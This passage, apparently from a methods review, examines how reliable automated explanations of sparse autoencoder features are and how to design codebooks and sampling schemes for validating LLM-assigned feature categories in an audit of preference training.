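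A feature's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, four strongly and one weakly. A language model identified the weak one 51% of the time, so weak and strong passages often differ visibly. An explanation based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may therefore fit those passages but be wrong about much of the feature's ordinary activity.

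### How many explanations are wrong

Features have no true description to check an explanation against, so researchers estimate the error rate indirectly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B, treating Neuronpedia's explanations as the correct answers. A judge model then rated how closely each new explanation matched Neuronpedia's. The researchers reviewed 100 cases with the lowest possible rating by hand and found that the Neuronpedia explanation was at fault in 43.5% of them and the trained model's explanation in about 27%. The rest were mistakes by the judge or features that are active too rarely to describe well.

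One of these features activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia describes it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". A labeller and a human checker would agree that the feature is about computing. Li and colleagues looked only at cases where the two explanations had nothing in common, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia.

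Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give a more general picture, based on 1,000 randomly chosen features at one layer of Gemma-2 2B. They score each explanation from 0 to 1 in four ways. Clarity tests whether sentences written to fit the explanation activate the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness is a similar comparison for natural passages that a model has rated as containing the concept or not. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations occur only with that concept. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the output: the researchers steer the feature at several strengths and count how often the model's continuations contain the concept. If $r_0$ is the share that do so with the feature at zero, and $r_{max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

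$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(r_{max} - r_0,\; 0)}{1 - r_0}.$$

| Source of explanations | Features in the autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

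The second row has the lowest scores. It also matches the 2B audit in model, autoencoder size and source of explanations, though perhaps not in layer. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

Some of this imprecision doesn't matter to an auditor who sorts features into broad groups. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". The explanation has low clarity, but a labeller would put the feature in the same category if it gave the whole expression. Explanations harm the audit when they are wrong enough to change the category, and the four scores don't count these cases separately.

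Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, looked at what kind of failure is most common. They built a visual tool for diagnosing explanations and had three interpretability researchers use it on all 16,384 features at one layer of Gemma-2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating passages and three explanations from different models. The experts sorted features into five groups:

- well explained;
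- explanations that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix;
- explanations that miss a pattern of context, such as topic or tone;
- noisy features, whose passages have no coherent pattern;
- pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily.

In about two hours, each expert assigned final diagnoses to 85–106 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. By this count, 45–51% of features were well explained and 43–46% were noisy.

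The totals depend almost entirely on the classifier, which did poorly when tested. One author, with help from a language model, reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. Kim and colleagues then calculated macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score per group and averages the scores, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. The three experts' manual diagnoses scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, while the diagnoses propagated by the classifier scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25. Pooling the experts' work raised the overall score to 0.62, mostly because one expert's manual diagnosis could replace a propagated one from another.

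These scores probably understate the classifier's quality on the full set, because the tool is designed to send ambiguous features to people. The reference diagnoses are also one person's judgment. Where two experts had diagnosed the same feature, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was between 0.48 and 0.66, and they disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones. The 45% figure for noisy features is therefore rough, but all three experts found noise to be by far the most common failure. Automatic scores were worse at finding noise, and a rule based only on score thresholds classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

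The study also suggests that people judge explanations better if they read the passages first. One expert read the explanations first and later had to reverse three diagnoses. The two who started with the passages did not show this pattern. Three people are too few to establish an effect, but the concern applies most strongly to the human check in the 2B and 9B audits, where the coder never saw the passages.

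### Explanations that fit only some inputs, or too many features

An explanation can be right about the passages it came from and fail on other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence can change script without changing its wording or meaning. Using 300 sentences, Karne selected features of Gemma-3 27B whose explanations named a topic and that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. Such a feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence.

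At the deepest of the four layers tested, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings, 15.4% of the Russian originals, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. That bias does not affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts, where the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Yet in a manual check, the explanations were largely accurate for the passages they were based on. Other features may have responded to the Serbian text instead, but Karne did not examine this.

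The same thing can happen in audits without Serbian text, whenever the text used to write the explanations differs from the text on which the auditor measures the ablation's effect. Explanations are usually based on passages from a general corpus, while an audit of preference training uses prompts and model answers.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations also tend to be too broad, and that testing them against sentences close in meaning to the activating ones exposes this better. Many features can also have the same explanation. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different explanations in a public set of 722 features with explanations written by experts. About 82% of the features shared their explanation with at least one other,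 and 101 had the explanation "plural nouns".

Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. The explanations provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features. Detection and similar scores can't reveal this problem, because an explanation that is true of a hundred features can predict the activity of each of them well. McCann proposes testing explanations on passages that activate one feature but not a similar one, which takes roughly 32 times the resources of a single detection score.

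A shared explanation harms an audit by category only if the features that share it belong in different categories. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" features are active mainly in algebra or scientific text, and others predict particular words, such as "are" and "were". A labeller given only the shared phrase cannot tell such features apart, so if they belong in different categories, it will mislabel some of them however capable it is. The set covers two models and many layers, so an audit of one layer would probably find less duplication among explanations of the same quality. McCann argues that explanations written by models are duplicated even more often, but did not test this.

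### What triggers a feature and what it does

Even a perfect description of the passages that activate a feature may be the wrong basis for a causal claim, because an ablation measures how the feature affects the output, not what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to promote expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", but an explanation based on the passages would mention only business.

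Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing a feature by its output. The first multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

The largest entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

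They then tested these descriptions against the usual ones based on top passages. For the input test, a model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random ones, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description. On features from the main activation of Gemma-2 2B, the usual explanations passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two output-based methods. Random choice would give 33%. If the judge picks at random whenever the description doesn't identify the effect, the usual explanations identified it for only about 24% of features, and the better output-based method for about 35%. The usual explanations did better on the input test.

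The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, and for 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the other. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% were unrelated. Similar or more general descriptions would often fall into the same broad category, so the danger lies mainly in the last two groups. These groups could make up a larger share of features whose descriptions failed a test.

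Choosing explanations with high scores may not help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues (2024), who found that several activity-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score.

This distinction is especially important for the audit by Ferrao and colleagues. In an ordinary ablation, what triggers a feature still matters, because removing the feature changes nothing on tokens where it was inactive. But their adapter has its own weights and can push a feature on tokens where the feature is inactive, and the ablation removes only this push. The calculation does not include the feature's usual trigger, which is what the explanation describes. This may be why the adapter strengthens feature 10827, "Legal terminology", on questions about Broadway actors. The explanation could correctly describe when the feature is active without explaining why pushing it lowers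 the loss.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that steering a feature can have effects its explanation doesn't predict. They steered by adding a feature's direction to the activation with different signs and strengths. The explanation of one feature of Gemma-2 2B described an AI model's disclaimers, such as saying that it has no feelings, and its comparisons of itself with humans. Without steering, 97% of the answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate negative steering reduced this to 61%, as one might expect from weakening a disclaimer feature. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 6% to 100%, and the text was as fluent as before.

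A labeller is unlikely to file a feature about disclaimers under style. But steering the feature negatively changed the tone of every answer, and the audit's style question includes markers of tone. It is unclear how common such cases are. In a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, steering a similar feature also switched the output to another voice, but most of that text was repetitive. A planned screen of 50 Qwen features found no further clean case. The researchers think this is because strong steering had already degraded Qwen's output.

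Their experiments with several features are relevant to set ablations. They suppressed features by steering with a fixed push at every token, which differs from switching a feature off but resembles what the adapter does. Three Qwen features had explanations about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of 12 recipes, contained meaningless placeholder codes in place of content. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways. None of the explanations for the first three features would lead an auditor to expect an effect on recipes. The effect measured in a set ablation may likewise come from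 a joint role that no single explanation mentions.

### Why these mistakes may be selective

If explanations were wrong at random, they would add another attenuation factor, as in the formula above. But errors that arise because a feature's effect differs from its trigger are less likely to be random. The features most at risk of a wrong label are those whose effects on the output the explanation fails to predict, and the auditor's outcome is also an effect on the output.

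The direction of the bias is harder to guess. A feature that is active on full stops or list markers will probably get an explanation about punctuation and a style label, but it may influence what the model says next, such as whether it gives a warning. The audit would then count an effect on content as an effect of style. A feature that responds to legal text but promotes headings would bias the result the other way, because the labeller would leave it out of the style set. Noisy features that end up in a category by accident dilute its average effect if their own effects are small and inflate it if they are large.

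None of these studies measured whether errors in explanations are related to ablation effects. Kim and colleagues diagnosed explanations but ran no ablations. Cho and colleagues ablated features individually, but only features that respond to one word, which leave little room for error in an explanation. To settle the question, someone would have to ablate ordinary features one by one and compare the effects of those with good and bad explanations.

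### Better explainers and descriptions of effects

There is good evidence that automated explanations are getting better at describing what triggers a feature. When Puri and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o as the explainer, average clarity rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and purity from 0.66 to 0.73. The explainers that Li and colleagues trained were slightly better than Neuronpedia's explanations at predicting activity, with a correlation of about 0.45 against 0.43. Ma and colleagues also improved explanations by giving them a structured format and revising them in several rounds.

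Faithfulness, however, hardly changed. It was 0.17 with both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, and no explainer that Puri and colleagues tried scored above 0.19. Showing the explainer 50 passages instead of 5 made no difference either. The passages contain little direct evidence about the feature's effect on the output, so current models would also have to guess it, though they would surely write better summaries than the older models tested. The faithfulness score also counts only increases in a concept, so it gives no credit for describing a feature that suppresses one.

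The more promising remedy is to give the labeller evidence about a feature's effects. In a separate comparison by Puri and colleagues, descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes scored 0.29 for faithfulness, against 0.21 for both Neuronpedia's explanations and the team's own, but they were less clear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results by combining evidence about a feature's inputs and its effects. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both the input and output tests. Finding the promoted tokens adds little computation because it takes one matrix multiplication.

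Output-based methods can also describe features that have no activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma-2 that Neuronpedia lists as never active and used output-based descriptions to construct inputs for them. These inputs activated 62% of the features taken from the model's main activation. A labeller that depends on passages cannot describe such features, although an adapter can still push along their directions.

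These methods would probably introduce their own errors. They describe features through the model's vocabulary, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that this may fail for features that words don't express well, such as those that track position in a text. Punctuation and list markers are tokens and should be easy to spot, but text length and layout, which the audit also counts as style, may not be. A feature with a weak effect will also tend to give an uninformative list of tokens. If the labeller puts all these features in "other", the style and alignment sets will keep mainly features with strong effects, and both averages will be too high.

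The description of the disclaimer feature would also depend on whether the researcher amplified or weakened it, and by how much. An auditor of an adapter can address this by recording token changes at the signs and strengths the adapter uses, on the same prompts as the ablation.

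## Writing the codebook

Even an accurate explanation of a feature does not determine which category the feature belongs to. A feature that is active when people admit mistakes could count as honesty, as apology or as neither, and the audit's result depends on the choice. Content analysts, who turn texts into data by sorting them into categories, record such choices in a codebook. It defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases so that coders working independently can reach the same answer. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) follows the textbooks by Krippendorff and Neuendorf in treating a codebook as a measuring instrument, which can be badly made.

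*Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues, 1998) divides an entry into six parts: the category's name, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. It helps to include a borderline example as well as a clear one, with the reason for the decision, because coders seldom disagree about clear cases. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a similar format that both people and language models can read. One of its entries, from a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, but excludes most clashes with the police, which have their own category. The negative example, a mob that beat police officers during a raid on a gambling den, would count as a riot without that exclusion.

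Researchers who use the same word often define it differently. One American project counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while a widely used scheme for coding international events excludes them. Both definitions are legitimate, so a labeller needs more than the word "protest" to apply the intended one. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) therefore separates scoring errors, in which the labeller misapplies a complete definition, from conceptualisation errors. The latter occur when the definition leaves out something that matters to the researcher, so even a labeller that follows it perfectly produces wrong labels.

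In one simulated study, peaceful protests raised an outcome by 1 and violent events lowered it by 5. Experts labelled 1,000 events without mistakes, a noisy labeller labelled 10,000, and a statistical method used the experts' labels to correct for the labeller's errors. When the codebook excluded violent events, the estimates centred on the true value at every error rate from zero to 20%. When the codebook did not mention violence, the experts counted violent events as protests, and the estimate was wrong at every error rate, including zero. More expert labels would not have corrected it.

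### The prompts in the preference-training audit

The two prompts that Ferrao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 also served as their codebook. The alignment prompt groups honesty with nine other kinds of feature, so even if DeepSeek and the human coder agreed on every label, the ablation would measure the effect of all ten kinds together.

Suppose, hypothetically, that honesty features make up a tenth of the alignment set and each has ten times the effect of any other feature in the set. If effects add up, the set's average is 1.9 times the effect of a non-honesty feature, and an honesty feature has more than five times the average effect. At 9B, style came out about 5.5 times as strong as alignment, so an honesty feature would matter nearly as much as a style feature, and the published figures don't rule this out.

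The style prompt has a different problem, which is that the name "formatting-related" is narrower than the prompt's list. A labeller that relies on the name could leave out features for formal or informal tone, which are on the list but depend on word choice. This might explain some of the 44 style features that DeepSeek missed in the 9B sample, though the validation table doesn't show which features those were.

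Some of the rules conflict. They give proper nouns as an example of capitalisation, which counts as formatting, and names as an example of factual knowledge, which does not. Feature 2857 at 9B has the explanation "Proper nouns (names, locations)", so it fits both lists. It is also one of the ten features that the adapter strengthens most in that model. At 2B, "Mathematical notation" could refer to special symbols or to mathematics as a topic, and that feature is in the top ten too. Neither prompt ranks its rules, so the labeller has to choose between them. Both prompts also introduce their lists with "includes but is not limited to", so the labeller has to decide what else belongs in the category.

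There is also no rule for features that fit both alignment and style. The two labels came from separate questions, so a feature could receive both. Yet the two sets add up to exactly the size of the combined set at 2B and exceed it by only two at 9B, so hardly any feature can have received both labels. So little overlap is surprising for two separate questions with error rates this high. Perhaps a later step kept the sets apart, but the paper does not describe one.

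### From a draft to a frozen codebook

An auditor first chooses the unit of coding, which is the evidence coders use to make their decisions. A labeller can read thousands of short explanations, but errors in the explanations carry over into the labels. Activating passages are closer to the feature itself. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used these passages to sort the features of models that inferred connections in unrelated data. GPT-4o suggested categories from the activation evidence, and human experts made the final choice. Expert review probably catches some bad labels, but these experts had seen GPT-4o's suggestions, so their choices were not an independent check on GPT-4o.

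When a claim is about what features do, the best unit to code is evidence of their effect on the output, such as the tokens they promote. But coders should not see how much ablating each feature changed the loss. A coder who knows that a feature has a large effect on the loss may look harder for a reason to call it style, and the labelling errors would then depend on the size of that effect.

The people and the labeller can use different evidence. A labeller can read 65,000 explanations while people study the passages and promoted tokens of a few hundred features. Comparing the labeller's output with the people's reference labels then reveals errors in the explanations as well as in the sorting, which the check by Ferrao and colleagues could not do.

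The auditor next decides whether a feature may belong to several categories. If each feature gets exactly one, the codebook needs an "other" category and a rule for choosing between two categories that both apply. Alternatively, the auditor can code each category separately as yes or no, and ablate the features with two yeses as a separate set. Coding them separately preserves more information and suits concepts such as honesty and tone that can occur together.

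Even if the labeller gives a separate answer for each entry, it is safer to show it all the entries at once. In Halterman and Keith's example, a model might label a drone strike as an assassination if the prompt omits the separate category for drone assassinations. In their preliminary tests, asking about one category at a time was no more accurate.

The next step is a pilot. In the procedure MacQueen and colleagues describe, one or two people draft the list of categories, the whole team reviews the definitions, and at least two coders label the same material and compare results. They repeat this check at intervals. The pilot should use people before a language model, because people who find a gap in the rules tend to ask about it, while a model can give a plausible label without any sign that the rules were incomplete. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure.

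Some disagreements in a pilot don't call for a new rule. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into parts that come from the item, from the coder's lasting tendencies, and from the moment, such as tiredness. To tell these apart, the auditor can have each coder relabel some of the pilot features a few days later. An error caused by tiredness will usually disappear. If one coder keeps including every feature about crime under honesty, that coder needs training or a clearer exclusion. If everyone hesitates over the same feature, the definition may have a gap.

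Some features will stay ambiguous under any definition. *(Re)Establishing quality criteria for content analysis* (Haim, Hase and colleagues, 2023) describes work on "valid disagreement", in which coders differ because the content really does support more than one reading. Forcing coders to pick an answer would hide this ambiguity. With a "cannot tell" code, the auditor can count the ambiguous features and run the ablation with and without them.

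Once pilot rounds stop raising new questions, the auditor freezes the wording and has the coders label features they have not seen. Agreement on the pilot features is weak evidence that the codebook is good, because the coders remember what they decided in discussion. For the same reason, Halterman and Keith propose a strict test of completeness, in which two experts who have only the codebook and do not talk to each other should agree almost perfectly. Alternatively, they would have experts in the field agree that the codebook covers every aspect that matters. The preference-training audit had a single coder, so it cannot pass the first test, and the paper does not report an expert review of the codebook's coverage.

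### An entry for honesty

Here is how an entry for honesty could look if coders see both a feature's explanation and its activating passages.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name | Honesty and deception |
| Brief definition | The feature responds to whether someone is truthful or tries to mislead. |
| Full definition | The passages have in common that a person, character, organisation or AI system lies, confesses, hides something in order to mislead, or tells the truth. The text may show this or discuss it. |
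| Use for | Lies, fraud, confessions, false promises, accusations of lying, praise for candour. |
| Do not use for | Mistakes made in good faith; uncertainty; "true" and "false" as values in code; secrecy without deception, such as passwords; refusals, violence, bias or planning, unless deception is part of them. |
| Clear example | "Confessions of having lied to a friend": yes. |
| Borderline example | "The word 'honestly' at the start of a sentence": no, unless the passages are about truthfulness. The word alone usually just sets a tone. |
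| If rules conflict | The passages override the explanation. The exclusions override the list of uses. If the passages have nothing in common, answer "cannot tell". |

The next table applies the old prompts and the new entry to four invented explanations. The answers come from a plain reading of the wording, assuming the passages match the explanations.

| Invented explanation | Old alignment prompt | Old style prompt | New honesty entry |
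|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who hide their motives from a friend | yes | no | yes |
| Descriptions of street violence | yes | no | no |
| Apologies for being unable to answer | yes | no | no |
| "Honestly" and "frankly" as informal sentence openers | unclear | yes | no |

The old alignment set would contain at least three quite different features, only one of which concerns honesty. The last row is unclear because its explanation fits both honesty, which the old prompt includes, and simple linguistic patterns, which it excludes.

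An auditor who wants to know whether preference training makes a model overconfident could reasonably count expressions of uncertainty as honesty, and would need to change only a line or two of the entry. Leaving them out also makes the category rarer, which lowers a labeller's precision even if its error rates stay the same.

### Whether language models apply the definition

A labeller might sort by its own sense of a name such as "honesty" instead of by the definition it was given. Halterman and Keith tested for this in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one test they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and in another they swapped the names among the definitions. A labeller that follows the definitions should do as well as before, but both models did worse. Halterman and Keith also added a rule that a category does not apply if the document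 mentions an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into documents. The models followed this rule poorly too.

Some individual errors fit the same pattern. A codebook for party manifestos excludes education from its category for support of the welfare state. Mistral-7B, one of the two models, still gave that category to a sentence in favour of more money for education, with education as an alternative. Accuracy mostly fell when the researchers removed parts of the codebook entries, but in one comparison Mistral did better with only the category's name than with the name and its definition.

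He and colleagues found clearer evidence that models do use definitions. They had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters label what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories. The average macro-F1 was 0.46 with the category names alone, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 with examples and rules for confusing cases. When neutral names replaced the real ones, models with the definitions in their prompt still scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on a similar measure, while models with only examples scored 0.15. Swapping the names among the definitions lowered the scores to below 0.2, but that result is hard to interpret because other parts of the prompts still used the names in their original sense.

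When He and colleagues listed the full entries in reverse order in the same study, 21% of the labels changed, although accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 before and 0.625 after). Reordering the entries could therefore substantially change which features an auditor ablates as a set, even if the validation results look just as good.

Larger models do better. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts for GPT 5.4 and three other models. One task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise, and the other two were to rate, on a technical scale few people outside the field know, how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about other players. The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy in per cent.

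| Task | One-line instructions | One line plus examples | Full codebook, no examples | Full codebook plus examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises (21 examples) | 73 | 90 | 74 | 88 |
| Reasoning, voting game (13) | 47 | 85 | 81 | 84 |
| Reasoning, coordination games (5) | 50 | 70 | 81 | 82 |

The category names in the reasoning tasks don't reveal what the categories mean, so GPT 5.4's gain of more than 30 points from the full text shows that it used the codebook. On promises, the full text without examples made almost no difference. The model already had a concept of a promise, and it took worked examples to bring its labels closer to the human coders' labels. Honesty is also a familiar word, so an honesty entry probably needs well-chosen borderline examples more than a longer definition.

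These accuracy figures are probably higher than an auditor would get on all features, because Çelebi and Penczynski scored only messages on which two human coders had agreed, which removed many borderline cases. They also found that paraphrasing a prompt without examples changed accuracy by less than one point, but as the reversed entries showed, accuracy can hold steady while many labels change. They cite studies in which 8 to 12% of classifications changed between runs of an identical prompt.

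DeepSeek V3 is much larger than the open models that did badly in these tests, and current models are stronger than GPT 5.4, so a labeller today may well follow definitions more closely. An auditor can check this before anyone codes features by hand, and a few hundred explanations are enough. The auditor labels them several times, with the entries in reverse order, with neutral names, and with an invented exclusion, then counts how many labels change when they should not. Automated labelling is cheap, so these reruns should cost little even with a much longer prompt.

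### Short prompts, full codebooks and new validation

The evidence favours giving a capable model the full codebook, much as people would read it. Çelebi and Penczynski found that GPT 5.4 did about as well with a raw codebook, including notes on how to pay the human coders, as with a cleaned version. Changing the layout, giving the model a professional role, or letting it reason at length before answering had no reliable benefit. On one of the reasoning tasks with one-line instructions, letting the model reason at length lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

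Smaller models, by contrast, did best on the voting-game task with the full category definitions but little or no background. Layout can matter for them too. When Halterman and Keith rearranged a codebook on American protests into separate definitions and clarifications, the F1 scores of their two models rose from about 0.5 to between 0.61 and 0.65. The same change barely affected scores on the manifesto codebook, which has 142 categories. A short prompt may be enough for a category like punctuation, where the auditor's definition matches the ordinary meaning, but auditors should check this in a pilot.

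A prompt's precision and recall apply only to its exact wording and the exact model used. An auditor who changes either one has to validate again, since even reordering the entries can change a fifth of the labels. Anyone using a commercial model should also record its version, because the provider may replace the model without changing its name.

A new validation also needs new features. If the auditor rewrites an entry after seeing which features the labeller got wrong, those features become part of the pilot, and the labeller's score on them will probably be too high. The same is true of features used as examples in the prompt or to fine-tune the labeller. Fine-tuning can be worth the extra coding. Halterman and Keith used about 21,000 training examples to raise Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistan codebook from 0.53 to 0.82.

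Validation does not carry over to another autoencoder either. Ferrao and colleagues used the same style prompt and labeller for both models, but recall for the 9B model was less than half that for the 2B model.

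## Choosing the features that people check

People can check a few hundred features out of tens of thousands, so an auditor has to estimate the labeller's error rates from a sample. This works only if the auditor knows how likely each feature was to enter the sample. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) state the condition for documents labelled by language models. Researchers must know the probability that an expert checks each document, and that probability must be above zero for every document.

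The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ enters the sample, let $R_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the labeller got the feature wrong. The auditor counts each error found $1/\pi_i$ times:

$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,e_i.$$

A feature with a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample stands for 200 features. Since $R_i$ equals $\pi_i$ on average, the sum equals the true number of errors on average, however biased the labeller is. But weighting can't correct for features that have no chance of being selected.

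An auditor who only checks precision breaks this condition, because the features that the labeller left out have no chance of being checked. For the 9B style labels, such an auditor would have confirmed 23 of the 28 labelled features and found none of the 44 that the labeller missed.

### Three ways to draw the sample

Ferrao and colleagues used a simple random sample, in which every feature has the same probability of selection. Such a sample needs no weights and includes features with and without the label, but it contains few features of any rare kind. If honesty features make up 2% of an autoencoder, 300 random features include about six of them, and a labeller with 53% recall will have missed about three. Features with a large influence are rare too. A random sample of 300 of the 65,536 features at 2B has a 63% chance of including none of the 100 that the adapter steers most often.

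An auditor can instead stratify by label, which means fixing in advance how many features to check from each labelled group. This gives a tighter estimate of precision but does little to find misses, which are scattered among the many features without the label. To find them, the auditor has to divide those features further by something that predicts a miss. Farahat divided the job postings without the label by whether they contained a keyword for remote work. Of the 28,500 that did not, 336 were read, and none was remote. By a standard rule, if $n$ random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, which here is 0.9%.

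An auditor looking for honesty features could similarly separate features whose passages contain words such as "lied" or "fraud". The auditor could also separate features by the labeller's own confidence. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated its confidence, and at one layer 22% of features fell below a cut-off of 0.8. Even if checks find no misses, a large group could still contain many. In the 2% example, about 59,000 features would lack the honesty label. If 300 checks among them found no honesty feature, the group could still contain 590, nearly half of the category.

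A third design also stratifies by measured effect or by how often a feature is active. With single ablations, the auditor knows each feature's effect before anyone checks its label. With a set ablation, the auditor can use how often and how strongly the adapter steers each feature. Suppose 200 features account for most of the adapter's effect. The auditor could check all 200 and a random 100 of the rest, and would then know the correct categories of the features behind most of the effect. This gives a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong overall, because each of the 100 represents 653 features, so one error among them changes the estimate by 653. The design is still usually a good choice for comparing the effects of style and alignment.

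### Reweighting a stratified sample

If a sample contains the same number of features from each labelled group, the raw counts give the right precision but the wrong recall. In the brain-activity study by Guo and colleagues, two students checked 100 features from each of GPT-4's categories, so the study can illustrate how to correct the recall. The table below covers layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, which has 16,384 features. The rows are GPT-4's categories, and the middle columns show how the students categorised the 100 features from each.

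| GPT-4's category | Share of all features | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 41% | 82 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Syntactic | 22% | 3 | 86 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Lexical | 11% | 5 | 3 | 84 | 1 | 7 |
| Prediction | 18% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 79 | 14 |
| Other | 8% | 6 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 62 |

Each checked semantic feature stands for about 67 features, and each checked "other" feature for only 13. If $w_j$ is the share of features that GPT-4 put in category $j$, and $p_{jk}$ the fraction of those that the students put in category $k$, then

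$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{w_k\,p_{kk}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{jk}}.$$

GPT-4 and people would both call 33.6% of all features semantic (0.41 × 82). The other four rows add 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, so people would call 36.0% of all features semantic, and GPT-4's recall is 93%. For "other", which in this study means that a feature has no consistent pattern, GPT-4 matched people's label on 5.0% of all features (0.08 × 62). It missed another 8.7%, mostly features it had called semantic or prediction, so its recall is 36%.

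| Category | Recall from raw counts | Reweighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 82% | 93% |
| Syntactic | 86% | 87% |
| Lexical | 84% | 78% |
| Prediction | 79% | 85% |
| Other | 62% | 36% |

The reweighted recall for "other" has a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 45%, so sampling error alone does not explain the gap from 62%. GPT-4 seems to assign a pattern to many features in which people see none. Those features dilute the sets that Guo and colleagues ablate.

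The published figures are not fully consistent. Guo and colleagues write that the table shows 14% disagreement overall and that the students relabelled 11% of the semantic features. In the table, the students disagreed with GPT-4 on 21% of the 500 features, or 19% after reweighting, and relabelled 18% of the semantic ones. The 14% could be the students' disagreement with each other, or an average over several layers. The students also placed exactly 100 features in each category, which the design does not require and which would be a remarkable coincidence. The discrepancy matters because Guo and colleagues later test their results by flipping up to 20% of the labels, and they describe 20% as well above the real error rate.

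### Leaving out the difficult features

Agreement also looks better when the sample contains only clear cases. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) sort features without reading any passages. They calculate which tokens a feature promotes and call the feature semantic if it passes three thresholds: its top tokens are spelled alike, the model represents them similarly, and its influence is concentrated on few tokens. To validate this rule, they asked a language model whether the top five tokens of each sampled feature shared one meaning. Its answers matched the rule on about 92% of features, with an average kappa of 0.83.

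The sample consisted of 1,000 features per layer that passed all three thresholds and 1,000 that failed all three. Features that passed one or two were left out, although the rule classifies them as non-semantic. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models pass all three. If, hypothetically, another quarter failed all three, half of the features would be mixed cases, and if the judge agreed with the rule on only 60% of those, overall agreement would be 76%. Reweighting the published sample can't provide real figures for this calculation, because the mixed features had no chance of selection.

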